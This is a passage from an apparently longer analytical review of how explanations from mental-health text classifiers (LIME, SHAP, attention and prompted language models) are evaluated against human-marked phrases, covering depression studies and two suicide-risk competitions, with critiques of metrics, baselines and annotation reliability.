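Zirikly and Dredze built three fairly simple classifiers because they wanted to compare explanations rather than reach the highest accuracy. The first was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word in the tweet. The second was a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) with 256 hidden units. For each of these two designs, they trained ten models, one for depression and one for each of the nine symptoms. The third was a multitask model, which learned to predict depression and all nine symptoms at once.

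Logistic regression was the best of the three at detecting depressive tweets, with an F1 of 0.673, compared with 0.611 for the multitask model. The perceptron had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.249. Depressive tweets make up 24.9% of the test set (377 of 1,516), so the perceptron evidently flagged every tweet.

LIME then ranked the words in each of the 105 tweets by their influence on the classifier, and Zirikly and Dredze kept the top ten. In one condition, these came from the depression model alone. In another, they pooled the depression model's words with those from the symptom models and took the ten with the highest scores. They used a symptom model's words only if that model had predicted the symptom and the tweet had been correctly flagged as depressive.

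A highlight counted as correct if it fell wholly or partly within a marked phrase. For example, "lost hope" would match "lost hope in life". A match on pronouns or function words alone did not count. Zirikly and Dredze argue that a clinician needs to see only part of a phrase to understand why the model signalled depression.

That is fair for "lost hope", but single words can lose a phrase's meaning. In another example, the writer suspects that they are "not even mentally ill" and just want attention. The reference highlight is "mentally ill", without the negation, so a model that picks out "mentally" and "ill" scores a match on words the writer used to doubt that they were ill. Figurative language causes a similar problem. About 40% of the depressive tweets in D2S use metaphor or sarcasm, according to Yadav and colleagues, who list "body is begging" among the expressions for trouble sleeping.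 A clinician would learn little from "body" or "begging" alone.

### Gains of one or two tweets

Zirikly and Dredze report only recall. The scores in both conditions are whole numbers of tweets divided by 105, so they apparently count the tweets in which at least one of the ten words overlapped a marked phrase. This measure is more lenient than recall over words.

| Model | Depression words only | With symptom words added | Gain |
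|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.610 (64 tweets) | 0.629 (66 tweets) | 2 tweets |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.267 (28 tweets) | 0.276 (29 tweets) | 1 tweet |
| Multitask model | 0.524 (55 tweets) | 0.533 (56 tweets) | 1 tweet |

The gains are far too small to support Zirikly and Dredze's conclusion that symptom models improve the explanations "regardless of the complexity of the underlying model". With 105 tweets, a 95% interval around 0.61 runs from about 0.52 to 0.70. Comparing the same tweets under both conditions is a more sensitive test, but it doesn't help much here. Even if logistic regression gained two tweets and lost none, two changes would go in the same direction by chance half the time.

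Pooling the words of ten models might help regardless of what the extra nine had learned. To control for this, they trained nine extra depression models on random samples of the same sizes as the symptom datasets and pooled those instead. Recall came to 0.60, 0.24 and 0.51, slightly lower than with the depression words alone. Pooling with the symptom models gave higher recall than this control, but again by only two to four tweets for each classifier.

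The comparison between classifiers also raises doubts about the proposal. Logistic regression matched the marks in 64 tweets without any information about symptoms, while the multitask model, which was designed around the symptoms, matched them in at most 56.

The scores for the separate symptoms suggest why the multitask model gained so little. Its words for poor concentration matched the marks in 54 tweets, although only one tweet in the sample has that label. The study used a symptom's words only where the model had predicted that symptom, so the model must have predicted poor concentration in at least 54 tweets. Its concentration output seems to have detected depression in general, and the other symptom outputs gave nearly the same recall. This is hard to reconcile with the precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.49 that Zirikly and Dredze report for concentration. Because the whole test set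 has only six tweets with that label, those figures would mean that the model flagged about four tweets.

The perceptron's results are even stranger, because its recall was exactly 0.267 for depression and for each of the nine symptoms. Ten separately trained networks would be unlikely to match the marks in 28 tweets every time if the highlights depended on what each network had learned.

### How ten random words would score

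A recall of 0.61 is hard to judge because ten words can be a large part of a tweet and the study gives no score for words chosen at random. Suppose a tweet has 25 different words, two of which are key words. The chance that ten random words miss both is (15/25) × (14/24), or 0.35, so random highlights would include at least one key word in 65% of such tweets. All three classifiers scored below that, and the perceptron scored only 27%.

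The 25-word tweet length and the two key words are assumptions for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. With one key word, random highlights would succeed in 40% of tweets, well below the rates for logistic regression and the multitask model. But D2S tweets are often shorter than 25 words. Yadav and colleagues report an average of 13 words for the depressive ones, and in a 13-word tweet, ten random words would include at least one of two key words 96% of the time.

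The true chance baseline depends on the length of each of the 105 tweets and the phrases marked in it, so these results don't show that LIME did worse than chance. Zirikly and Dredze do not say how they scored depressive tweets that a classifier had missed. If those counted as failures, explanation recall would partly measure how well the classifier detected depressive tweets. Logistic regression found 63% of the depressive tweets in the test set and the multitask model found 51%, close to their explanation scores of 61% and 52%. Missed tweets can't explain the perceptron's score, because it flagged every tweet as depressive.

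Drawing ten random words from each tweet a thousand times would have shown whether LIME's highlights matched the annotator's phrases better than chance, and it would have taken little computation. Without that comparison, the scores do not show that any of the classifiers relied on the words the annotator considered important.

### Words from a different model

Zirikly and Dredze acknowledge that, for logistic regression and the perceptron, the symptom models are independent of the depression model, so their highlights "cannot technically be interpreted as having explained the depression model outputs". This limitation matters more than the size of the gains. Zirikly and Dredze still count the higher recall as a benefit, since the added words may direct a clinician to relevant parts of a flagged tweet.

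In a tweet about sleeplessness, the sleep model may rank "sleep" highly and push a word such as "today" out of the depression model's top ten. If the annotator marked "can't sleep", the explanation now scores a match, even though the depression model has not changed. That model may have used "today" and not "sleep", in which case the new list is more plausible but less faithful. This holds however small the measured gain is, because a matching word raises the score whichever model it came from. A fixed list of words such as "hopeless" and "worthless" could raise the score in the same way without using any model.

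The combined list could still be useful as a reading aid. But Zirikly and Dredze motivate their work by saying that clinicians need to understand why a model identified a patient as depressed, and words from another model cannot show why.

Research outside mental health has found the same tension between matching people's judgement and reflecting how the model works. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) tested two language models, BERT and BART, on judging whether one sentence follows from another and on checking claims against evidence. They compared highlights of single words with highlights of linked passages, such as a phrase in a claim and the matching phrase in the evidence, allowing each kind the same number of words.

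The linked passages agreed better with human annotation but did worse on comprehensiveness, measured here as how often the prediction changed when the highlighted words were removed. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words in a passage, which make it coherent for a reader but often contribute nothing to the prediction. Single words always beat randomly selected words on comprehensiveness, yet often scored below them on agreement with people. Poor agreement with people, even below chance, therefore does not prove that a highlight misrepresents the model.

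Faithfulness to the model and agreement with human highlights can improve together. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work by Fayyaz and colleagues on large language models, in which attribution methods were more faithful than the models' own prompted explanations and also closer to human-marked passages. Because the two qualities can also rise separately, Sun argues in the later thesis for evaluating them separately.

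### Building the questionnaire into the model

Dalal, Tilwani and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross Attention Approach to Diagnostic Explainability Using Clinical Practice Guidelines*, tried to avoid borrowing words from a separate symptom model. Their classifier, PSAT, has nine attention blocks, one for each PHQ-9 question. Each block relates the words of a post to phrases associated with its question, and the highlights come from the attention weights. Dalal and colleagues say the questionnaire therefore plays a causal part in the model's reasoning. That is true of the design, but they report no test of whether deleting the most heavily weighted words in a post changes the prediction.

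The paper's main check on the highlights is its own measure, Average Knowledge Capture, which compares highlighted words with a structured vocabulary for the PHQ-9. PSAT takes its phrases from the same vocabulary, which gives it an advantage over the models it is compared with. On one dataset PSAT scored 50.4, against 23.7 for the next best model. The printed formula for the measure multiplies each similarity by its own logarithm, so a perfect match contributes zero and a partial match contributes a negative amount. The paper's positive scores must therefore come from some other version of the formula.

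A second comparison used phrases that annotators marked in CAMS, a collection of 5,051 posts labelled by the apparent cause of the writer's distress, such as work or a relationship. This is a better test because the marks do not come from PSAT's vocabulary. PSAT scored 0.47 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and the next best model scored 0.39.

Dalal and colleagues also asked five members of a university psychology department to write explanations for 15 posts. GPT-3.5 wrote PSAT's explanations for the same posts, using concepts that PSAT had picked out. The two sets were compared by software that counted features of the language, not rated by anyone with psychological training. The software found little difference, except that PSAT's explanations scored higher for "analytic" style. Average Knowledge Capture was also almost equal, at 0.350 for PSAT and 0.346 for the psychologists.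 Dalal and colleagues conclude that the content of PSAT's explanations is "at least as good as human explanations". Fifteen posts and a word-counting program cannot support that conclusion, and Dalal and colleagues themselves say that user acceptance needs more systematic study.

Another weakness concerns the annotation of PRIMATE, one of their datasets, which consists of 2,003 Reddit posts with a yes-or-no label for each PHQ-9 question. Dalal and colleagues say that six mental health professionals annotated it, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85. Milintsevich and colleagues say instead that five crowd workers annotated it and that professionals did quality control, after which kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.85.

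Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, relabelled 170 of the posts for loss of interest or pleasure and marked the supporting text. Kappa between the new and original labels was 0.09 when a mention of the symptom was enough for a positive label, and 0.03 when the post had to give clear evidence of it. Most of the errors were posts originally labelled positive in which Sirts found no sign of the symptom.

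These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since the 170 posts were all ones where a classifier had got at least one symptom wrong, and only Sirts relabelled them. Even so, a kappa of 0.85 after corrections did not guarantee that the labels matched a trained reader's judgement. The same caution applies to the 85% for the marked tweets.

### Marked cues of low self-esteem

Garg, Sathvik and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability Analysis of Psychological Concept Extraction and Classification in User-penned Text*, used more detailed reference highlights. In 465 Reddit posts showing low self-esteem, they distinguished three kinds of cue. Triggers are events that disturbed the writer, indicators express the low self-esteem itself ("I'm boring"), and consequences are signs of severe outcomes such as suicidal thoughts. Ideally, a classifier for low self-esteem would rely on the indicators.

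Three postgraduate students together produced a single set of marks, which two experts then accepted or rejected. The experts' kappas were 0.68 for triggers, 0.72 for indicators and 0.69 for consequences. Unlike the 85% for the tweets, these figures compare two people's verdicts and are corrected for chance. But they still measure how far the experts agreed on whether the students' marks were acceptable, not whether two people would mark the same words.

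Garg and colleagues scored highlights from LIME, although they describe their study as an analysis of attention. They compared the highlights with the marked cues using ROUGE, a measure for evaluating summaries that is based on shared words and word sequences. BERT's highlights scored 0.28 on indicators, 0.08 on triggers and 0.04 on consequences. The order was the same for the other six classifiers. Garg and colleagues regard this as promising, but would like models to rely even less on triggers and consequences.

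Here too a random baseline would have helped. The annotators marked an average of 14 words per post as indicators, about 9 as triggers and fewer than 2 as consequences, so randomly chosen words would also tend to match indicators best and consequences worst. The gap in scores between indicators and triggers is wider than the difference in length would suggest, so BERT may well have relied more on indicators than on triggers. But its score for indicators was about seven times its score for consequences, and the indicators contained about eight times as many words, so the low score for consequences is weak evidence that BERT did not use them.

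## Suicide-risk evidence in two competitions, 2024 and 2026

Each depression study used its own posts, marks and scoring rules, so nobody can rank the studies' highlights against one another. Two competitions on suicide risk allow a fairer comparison, because many teams searched the same Reddit posts for supporting passages and the organisers scored every team the same way.

### Evidence for a risk level given in advance

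The first competition was the 2024 shared task of the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych), described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task* (Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues, 2024). The posts came from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum about suicidal thoughts. In an earlier project, experts had rated each user's risk from their posts there. The organisers kept 125 of these users, with 162 posts between them. They excluded users rated "no risk" and favoured the higher levels, so only 13 users were rated low risk, while 74 were rated moderate and 38 severe.

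Two graduate students in clinical psychology then highlighted the passages that supported each user's rating. Their guidelines covered emotions, suicidal thoughts and plans, social support, psychiatric diagnoses and other risk factors. A senior clinical psychologist supervised two rounds of training, in which the students highlighted posts independently, discussed their disagreements and refined their highlights. Training ended when the organisers, inspecting the highlights by eye, thought that both students were capturing the most important phrases.

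Thirteen instances have marks from both students, with a relaxed F1 of 0.96 between them. Relaxed F1 counts any overlap as a match, the sample is small, and the students had spent two rounds learning to agree. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how far two clinicians would agree if they had never discussed the task. It also can't serve as a human benchmark for the competition, because the organisers scored the teams with a different measure.

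Teams received the posts, the risk levels and one worked example. *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts* (2024), by the UniBuc Archaeology team, notes that participants never received the students' highlights, so no system could learn the students' habits from them. The data agreement also barred teams from sending posts to commercial services. About half the language models in the official entries had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the results reflect small open models of early 2024.

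### Why long highlights scored well

Chim and colleagues scored the highlights with BERTScore, for which a language model turns every word into a vector that depends on its context. For a reference highlight e and a model's highlight h, R(e, h) takes each word of e, finds the most similar word in h and averages the similarities. P(e, h) does the same starting from the words of h. If E is the set of a user's reference highlights and H the set of the model's, then:

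recall = (1/|E|) × sum over e in E of [the highest R(e, h) for any h in H]

precision = (1/|H|) × sum over h in H of [the highest P(e, h) for any e in E]

The main measure was recall, which scores each reference highlight by its best match among the model's highlights, so adding another highlight can never lower it. The organisers therefore also reported a weighted recall. If a model marked more words than the students did for a given user, the organisers multiplied that user's recall by the ratio of words the students marked to words the model marked.

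In the invented post about sleeplessness and the shower, the psychologist marked 24 of 40 words, in four passages. Assume that a word scores 1 against itself and 0.8 against any other word, since models of this kind often give unrelated words quite high similarities. A model that highlights the entire post as one passage has a recall of 1.00, because every word the psychologist marked has an exact match. Precision should be much lower because of the extra words, but it is still 0.84. The best match for the 40-word highlight is an 8-word passage, so 8 words score 1 and 32 score 0.8. The harmonic mean of recall and precision is 0.91, about what a middling team achieved in the competition. Only the weighted recall reflects the excess highlighting, at 24/40, or 0.60.

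The weighting has the opposite flaw of never penalising a model for marking too little. If the model highlights only the irrelevant word "Third", each of the psychologist's words still scores 0.8 against it, so the weighted recall is 0.80, higher than if the model had highlighted the whole post. The exact figure depends on the assumed 0.8, but any measure with such a high floor will score very short highlights too highly.

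Two real entries show how much highlight length affected weighted recall. UZH_CLyp and MHNLP both had a recall of 0.910, but their weighted recalls were 0.742 and 0.197. Dividing weighted recall by recall gives 0.82 for UZH_CLyp and 0.22 for MHNLP. MHNLP's ratio is roughly consistent with highlights more than four times as long as the students'. Precision was similar for the two, at 0.916 for UZH_CLyp and 0.888 for MHNLP. It ranged only from 0.888 to 0.917 across all 15 teams, so it did very little to distinguish careful from indiscriminate highlighting.

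### SHAP, attention and prompting on the same posts

The overview lists each team's best entry by recall. The table gives seven of the 15.

| Team | How it chose the words | Recall | Precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SophiaADS | Classifiers picked whole sentences, with a prompted model as backup | 0.944 | 0.906 | 0.489 |
| UoS NLP | Prompted a 70-billion-parameter model with worked examples | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.527 |
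| UniBuc Archaeology | Prompted a small model | 0.939 | 0.890 | 0.390 |
| UZH_CLyp | Prompted a small model to act as a suicide-prevention therapist | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.742 |
| MHNLP | No paper submitted | 0.910 | 0.888 | 0.197 |
| SCALAR-NITK | Attention weights | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.784 |
| INF@UoS | SHAP scores from a risk classifier | 0.850 | 0.893 | 0.630 |

The attention-based entry came twelfth on recall and first on weighted recall. Short highlights keep most of their score under this weighting whichever words they cover, and the results table has no entry for random words of the same length, so the first-place result does not show that attention finds the right words once length is controlled for. Prompted entries appear near both ends of the weighted ranking, so how much a system marked probably mattered more than whether it used attention or a prompt.

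The SHAP entry, INF@UoS, came second to last on recall, but that result is doubtful for another reason. Its printed harmonic mean is 0.896, higher than both its recall and its precision, which is impossible for a harmonic mean of the two. Four other entries also have harmonic means too high for their recall and precision. This could happen if users for whom a team returned no highlights counted as zero in the recall but were left out of the harmonic mean. INF@UoS would then have had a recall of about 0.90 on the users for whom it returned highlights, close to UZH_CLyp, and its low rank would reflect missing output rather than poor highlights from SHAP.

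UniBuc Archaeology tried both approaches, running SHAP on a logistic regression that separated users at no risk from everyone else and also prompting a language model. The table shows the prompted run, which means that none of the team's official runs had a higher recall. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because recall favours long passages and SHAP scores individual words or short word sequences.

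The organisers supplied each user's risk level, so none of the explanations showed how an entry had itself judged that risk. A prompted model was given the level and told to produce reasons for it, which it could do without being able to assess risk. SHAP explained the predictions of a classifier that the team had trained for the purpose. If that classifier rated a user low and the experts had rated the same user severe, SHAP would have picked out the words behind the "low" rating, and the organisers would still have compared them with the students' reasons for "severe".

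Like the prompted models, the students looked for evidence to support a rating that other people had made. This encourages a reader to find something in every post and to overlook signs that point the other way. Precision was lower on average for users at lower risk, and Chim and colleagues suggest that the cues in their posts are subtler and that the absence of risk is harder to describe.

Teams could also write a summary of the evidence for each user. A language model estimated how likely each sentence in a team's summary was to contradict the students' summary. UZH_CLyp did best, with a mean consistency of 0.979. This scoring had a similar gap, because a vague summary contradicts very little and can score well even if it leaves out the most alarming thing the user wrote.

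Chim and colleagues say the task "cannot make any claims" that the evidence explains suicidal risk, and that a human expert would have to review it. They describe the work as a test of what language models can extract, and hope later research will establish causal links between such evidence and suicidality.

### The 2026 Cup and its annotators

The IEEE BigData 2026 Cup removed one limitation of the earlier task by making systems predict the risk level themselves. For each post from r/SuicideWatch, a system had to give one of four levels, quote the phrases that supported it, and say which of 24 risk and protective factors, such as hopelessness or social support, were present. The risk level counts for 0.4 of the final score, and the phrases and factors count for 0.3 each.

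The levels follow the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard clinical instrument. "Indicator" means that the writer expresses no suicidal thoughts. "Ideation" means suicidal thoughts without a plan, "Behavior" means a plan or self-harm, and "Attempt" means a recent or past suicide attempt. Teams could train their models on 1,635 labelled posts by 153 users, and a public leaderboard showed the models' scores on another 378 posts by 36 users.

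Accounts of who labelled the posts differ. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, which describes the system that placed third out of 53, calls the posts "clinician-annotated". *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the source of the data, credits three trained researchers in psychology and computer science, who settled disagreements by discussion. The organisers' proposal, *The 3rd IEEE BigData Challenge Cup* (Li, Wang and colleagues), also refers to "trained researchers". These last two accounts deserve more weight because they come from the people who made the dataset. If they are right, a good phrase score in the Cup shows agreement with researchers, some of them computer scientists, and not with practising clinicians.

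Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.84 for the risk levels and 0.79 for the factors. Neither document reports agreement for the phrases, and the 2025 paper does not list phrases among its three kinds of label. It is therefore unknown whether a phrase score of 0.80 is close to what a second annotator would get.

*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* provides some indirect evidence on how consistently the annotators assigned risk levels. In 93.3% of 163 pairs of nearly identical posts, they had given both posts the same level. Systems had to quote evidence verbatim, but Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Risk Prediction*, had to revise 28 evidence annotations that paraphrased the post or did not match its wording. They also dropped one post whose entire text was marked as evidence.

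### How phrase F1 works

The organisers scored matches between whole phrases instead of partial word overlap, which they had originally planned to use. A predicted phrase matches a reference phrase if one contains the other and the prediction has at most three times as many words as the reference. Each reference phrase can be matched only once. The phrase score is the average of the posts' individual F1 scores.

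If a post has one marked phrase, a system that returns one phrase scores either 1 or 0. If it returns two and one of them matches, precision is 0.50, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Many posts have only one marked phrase. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) count 587 posts with one phrase, 258 with two, 202 with three or more and 588 with none. On posts with none, a system scores 1 if it returns nothing and 0 if it returns any phrase.

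A program that never highlighted anything would therefore score 588/1,635, or 0.36. Feng and colleagues' best single model scored 0.787 across the 1,635 posts. If it handled every post without evidence correctly, its average on the posts with evidence was only 0.67. Reporting separate scores for posts with and without evidence would show how good the highlighted phrases are on posts that contain evidence.

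### Phrases that depend on the risk level

Because the annotators chose each risk level before marking phrases to support it, the two are closely linked. The counts in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* show how closely:

| Risk level, highest first | Posts with marked phrases | Posts without | Share with marked phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 114 | 0 | 100% |
| Behavior | 391 | 0 | 100% |
| Ideation | 519 | 0 | 100% |
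| Indicator | 23 | 588 | 4% |

All 1,024 posts above the lowest level have marked phrases, and 588 of the 611 at the lowest level have none. This is largely because the lowest level is defined as expressing no suicidal thoughts, which leaves no suicidal phrases to mark. A clinician asked to justify a low rating might still point to evidence such as a friend who checks in every day or a plan for next week. The Cup records these as protective factors for the whole post but does not highlight them.

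The best systems used this pattern. TRIDENT, the third-placed system, deletes all its phrases whenever its final risk level is Indicator. This rule is right for 96% of the Indicator posts in the training data. Hu and colleagues use the same rule. They removed the 23 exceptions from their data before training and testing the part of their system that finds phrases, so their test left out the rule's errors on those posts.

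Suppose a post expresses a wish to die but no plan. The annotators label it Ideation and mark one phrase. If the system finds the phrase but rates the post Indicator, it deletes the phrase, and its evidence score for the post falls from 1 to 0. In the opposite case, where the true level is Indicator and the system rates the post Ideation, returning any phrase also lowers the score from 1 to 0.

On the 378 leaderboard posts, one such mistake lowers the composite by about 0.4/378 through the risk level, if the weighted F1 used for risk behaves roughly like accuracy, and by another 0.3/378 through the phrases. Ten such mistakes would lower it by about 0.019, which is more than the 0.014 gap between first and second place.

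A system that confuses Ideation with Behavior loses its risk score for the post, but the same phrase may still match. The phrase score therefore penalizes errors about whether there is any suicidal expression much more than errors about how serious it is. Yet Krishnan and colleagues were most concerned about the boundary between Ideation and Behavior.

Hu and colleagues counted the risk-rating errors that can lower the phrase score. Their risk model wrongly rated 42 posts as Indicator. Sending long posts to a version that could read more text reduced this to 37, which saved the evidence for five posts, while correct Indicator ratings fell only from 514 to 513. But 98 true Indicator posts still got a higher level, and the deletion rule doesn't protect those. Together the two kinds of error affected 135 of the 1,635 posts, so they could lose up to 8% of the phrase score, however well the system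 chose phrases.

The dependence may also explain part of a result from Feng and colleagues. Training a model on risk levels and phrases together, instead of phrases alone, raised the phrase score from 0.768 to 0.779 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 0.776 to 0.787 for a 72-billion-parameter model, possibly because a model trained to predict the risk level also learns when to return no phrases. They caution that joint training also gave the model more examples and more updates, so the risk levels themselves may not have caused the gain.

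### Whether the phrases explain the system's own rating

Systems in the Cup justified a risk level they had predicted, which sounds closer to a real explanation than the 2024 task, but the phrases often came from a different model than the prediction. In TRIDENT, one group of models produces the main risk ratings, and seven separate taggers then receive the rating and look for words to support it. Hu and colleagues also use separate models for the two jobs. Even if the taggers do their work perfectly, the phrases they select need not show why the risk models chose that level.

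*Beyond Final-Token Classification* (Li, Li and Gao, 2026) describes the system that came ninth. The program can return only exact passages from the post, which rules out invented quotations. But the risk model reads the full post, so the paper claims "verbatim grounding, not causal faithfulness". Deleting the quoted phrases and rerunning the model could help show whether its prediction depended on them, but none of the four system papers reports such a test.

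TRIDENT has one small exception, in which the highlighted words affect the rating. After the taggers have marked their phrases, three hand-written rules check only those phrases and can raise the risk level if the phrases describe a completed act. The rules changed the ratings of 8 of the 1,635 posts, correcting 7 and making 1 wrong. The same kind of rule did not help when applied to whole posts.

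*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* also tested whether the marked phrases help predict the 24 factors. A model trained on the phrases alone scored 0.1897, and one trained on random text of the same length from the same posts scored 0.1900. The phrases that justify a risk level therefore appear to be no better than arbitrary text for identifying hopelessness, a lack of support or the other factors.

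### Phrase scores and the null band

The published phrase scores lie close together, although they come from different sets of posts.

| System | Posts scored | Phrase F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT | 378 leaderboard posts | 0.795 |
| Feng and colleagues, 72-billion-parameter model | 1,635 training posts, held out by user | 0.787 |
| Feng and colleagues, MentalRoBERTa | The same 1,635 posts | 0.704 |
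| Li, Li and Gao | 1,087 training posts, held out by user | 0.761 |
| Hu and colleagues | A fifth of 1,611 cleaned posts, held out by post | 0.761 |
| No phrases for any post | 1,635 training posts | 0.360 |

Hu and colleagues' score is the hardest to compare with the others because they removed the awkward posts, averaged F1 differently, and allowed posts by the same user to appear in both the training and test data. People often repeat themselves across posts, so this overlap makes the test easier.

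*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* uses a null band to decide which differences between systems are real. A gap within the band could easily be chance. To find the band, the paper takes two copies of the same system that differ only in the random numbers used in training, scores both on 50 random selections of users, and records the gap each time. The band is the range that contains 95% of those gaps. It is ±0.056 with 372 posts by 32 users and ±0.014 with all 1,635 posts by 153 users. Selecting by user matters because posts by one person resemble each other, so the number of independent observations in the smaller set is closer to 32 than to 372.

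The audit applied this and related checks to 31 common techniques for improving a model, and only 5 passed. One earlier change had looked convincing because the confidence interval around its average gain excluded zero, but it then lowered the leaderboard score by 0.026. The selections overlap heavily, so drawing more of them narrows the interval without adding evidence. The paper therefore counts how often a change wins across paired scores from such selections, where it has them, and requires at least 80%. Otherwise, it generally disregards any gain smaller than the gap between repeated runs of one system.

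It has no null band for phrases, however, and it marks small differences there as unresolved, such as the 0.009 gained by accepting a phrase when two of the seven taggers agreed rather than three. If ±0.014 is even roughly right for phrases, the gain Feng and colleagues got from joint training is also too small to trust, as is the rise from 0.749 to 0.761 that Li, Li and Gao got from a new way of selecting phrases. Li, Li and Gao's gain was 0.023 on one group of users and 0.001 on another, which is itself a reason for caution. Feng and colleagues' large models beat MentalRoBERTa by 0.06 or more, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

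An ordinary tagger trained on the annotators' marks had a phrase score of 0.779, while a model given a written description of what counts as evidence, and asked which passages fit it, scored 0.483. The same description-based approach had worked very well for the factors, each of which has a definition in the codebook. *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* attributes the low score to the lack of any such definition for the phrases, beyond an instruction to mark whatever justifies the risk level. Much of a high phrase score may therefore come from learning where these annotators tended to start and end their highlights, and which of several alarming sentences they tended to choose. Other clinicians might choose differently for equally good reasons.

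### What soft and strict matching reward

BERTScore gives partial credit for any similarity, while phrase F1 counts each phrase as either a match or a miss. The invented post shows how differently they score the same highlights. The BERTScore figures again assume a similarity of 1 between identical words and 0.8 between different ones. The last column gives the word-by-word F1 used earlier.

| Model's highlights | BERTScore recall | Weighted recall | Phrase F1 | Word F1 |
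|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole post as one passage | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The whole post as four separate sentences | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| "sleeping", "shower", "screen", "favourite" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| "sleeping", "sick", "Depressing" | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Phrase F1 is 0 when the whole 40-word post is a single highlight, because that highlight is more than three times as long as any of the psychologist's passages. If the same 40 words are split into one highlight per sentence, the score is perfect, because each sentence contains one of the psychologist's passages and is short enough to pass the length limit. The four isolated words also get a perfect score, as they did under relaxed matching.

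Phrase F1 is the stricter metric on wording. If a model corrects a typo in its quotation, the quotation no longer matches under phrase F1, but its BERTScore falls only slightly. Requiring the original words makes sense when a reviewer wants to find the passage in the post, but it would be needlessly harsh on a written explanation that paraphrases the post accurately.

The soft measure's main weakness is that it hardly distinguishes good highlights from bad ones. The software's original three words share only "sleeping" with the psychologist's marks, yet their weighted recall is 0.83, close to the 0.85 for four words that each come from a different marked passage. Phrase F1 separates the two sets, at 0.29 and 1.00. It also lowers a system's score for highlighting an alarming sentence that the annotators did not choose, whereas BERTScore would raise it because the language is similar. The lower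 score is fair if the sentence was a worse reason than those the annotators chose, but not if it was just a different one, and neither competition asked a clinician to judge the unmatched highlights.

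## Depression symptoms: automatic overlap scores and experts' verdicts on the same explanations

In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) measured how much the passages a model quoted as explanations overlapped with passages annotators had marked, and asked two psychologists and a speech therapist whether the same quotations were relevant. Their best model had a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.57, and at least two of the three experts accepted 154 of its 209 explanations (74%).

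The models read a whole Reddit post and label it positive if it contains information about any symptom of depression in the writer. They do not name the symptom. For a positive post, they also copy out one or more passages as the reason for the label.

### Marked sentences put back into their posts

The reference highlights came from two collections of labelled Reddit sentences. For PsySym, described in *Symptom Identification for Interpretable Detection of Multiple Mental Disorders* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 31 volunteers labelled 8,554 sentences for 38 symptoms of seven disorders. Bao and colleagues used 14 of those symptoms. The volunteers, who included psychiatrists, attended a training session and had to pass a test. Three of them read each sentence, and a symptom counted as relevant if at least one of them marked it. Average kappa was 0.77 on whether a sentence was about a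 given symptom, but only 0.25 on whether the writer had it. For example, "I don't have panic attack" counts as relevant, although the writer is denying the symptom.

*BDI-Sen* (Pérez, Parapar and colleagues, 2023) covers the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, a widely used questionnaire. A sentence qualifies if it gives information about the writer's own state.

In both projects, software first picked out sentences that resembled descriptions of symptoms, and annotators judged only those. Bao and colleagues put the positive sentences back into the original posts and treated them as the correct explanations, but a post may contain other equally telling sentences that no annotator considered. The problem is worse in PsySym, whose 752 posts average 515 tokens (words or parts of words) and usually have one marked passage of about 13 tokens. The 357 posts from BDI-Sen average 127 tokens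 and 1.5 marked passages.

The largest test combined 223 positive posts from the two sources with 1,112 controls. These controls were fairly easy to recognise because Zhang and colleagues had taken them from people who never posted in mental-health forums and removed any that contained mental-health terms.

### One model or two

In the one-step design, a single model produces the label and the explanation together. The best one-step model, WT5, is a version of the language model T5 that Bao and colleagues trained to output "positive" followed by the quoted passages. In the two-step design, one model labels the post, and a separate T5 model then extracts passages from the posts labelled positive. Some of the suicide-risk systems also use different models for the label and the quotations. Bao and colleagues report no deletion test for either design.

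The explanations were scored with ROUGE-L, BLEU and token F1. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines precision and recall into an F1 score. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words. The table shows the scores for six of the ten systems on the combined test.

| System | Design | Positive posts found (of 223) | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU | Token F1 |
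|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT5 | One step | 209 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| WBART | One step | 211 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| T5 + T5 | Two steps | 206 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| MentalBERT + T5 | Two steps | 211 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted with 60 examples | 200 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| MentalMistral | Fine-tuned chat model | 191 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The trained models clearly learned something about which passages were marked. In a 515-token post, a 13-token passage picked at random would be the marked one about one time in 38. Bao and colleagues conclude that the one-step design often gives better explanations, but the evidence is weak. WBART scores lower than the two-step systems on two of the three measures. When Bao and colleagues trained and tested on BDI-Sen alone, a two-step system had the highest ROUGE-L, at 0.75 against 0.62 for WT5. That system found only 58 of the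 72 positive posts, while WT5 found 68, so its score may be higher because it missed the harder posts.

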